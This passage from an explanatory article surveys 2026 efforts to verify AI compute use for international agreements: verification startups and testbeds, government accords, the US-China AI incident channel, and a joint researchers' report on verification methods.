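Small organizations have done much of the building. Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, is making a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes work to check it, which is early work on the network devices the Oxford report asked for. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The attackers have technical authority over the test plan and publish their findings, including the failures. This is closer to what a hostile state would do than a bug bounty is. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* presents a public design that uses network taps and tries to avoid needing chips that both sides must trust.

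In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton (2026) estimates that about 15 engineers in the world work full time on verification, and that technical research aimed at international agreements has cost less than £15 million in total. Milton runs Amodo and admits that he is promoting his own business, but that gives him little reason to understate the size of the field. The Oxford report's forecast of workable verification within a few years depends on intense effort, and 15 engineers do not amount to one.

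Governments have done less. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in the August 2026 test of Google's Gemini model described earlier. That month, Milton was still urging Britain's AI Security Institute to set up a verification team. In November, the United States and eight other governments agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The accord may produce better records of chips and equipment, but it is aimed at risks involving China, and a treaty would need China's cooperation.

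There have been far more requests for government action than government programs. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the US to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and wants national AI institutes to build the technical capacity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a more modest start, in which the two countries share ways to detect dangerous abilities in models and use unofficial talks for less sensitive topics.

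### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official talks go back to the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result, while the United States at first issued no matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes. At a second summit in September, both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

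This goes further than the first step in the Oxford report, which only advised states to consider when to engage. But a state that sends an alert chooses what to report, and the other side cannot use the channel to check it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), sees it as an advantage that the two countries need only admit shared weaknesses and do not have to trust each other first. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026). In mid-November the next round of talks had not yet taken place, and the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain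 Unclear* (2026).

Relations between the US and China remain poor. Less than three weeks before the September summit, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. Companies in the same country can also be reluctant to submit to a rival's tests. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models, but did not conclude it.

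Researchers from the United States and China have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that had a member among the Oxford report's authors, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The 12 researchers who wrote it, including Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong and Jeffrey Ding, argue that verification could widen cooperation on risks that cross borders. They want governments to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and they describe three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also discuss how the two countries could develop these methods so that both trust the result.

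Harack and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and work with the authorities and companies concerned. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University is more confident, writing in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true for small computations, but Harack and colleagues judge that it is not yet true for large AI models.
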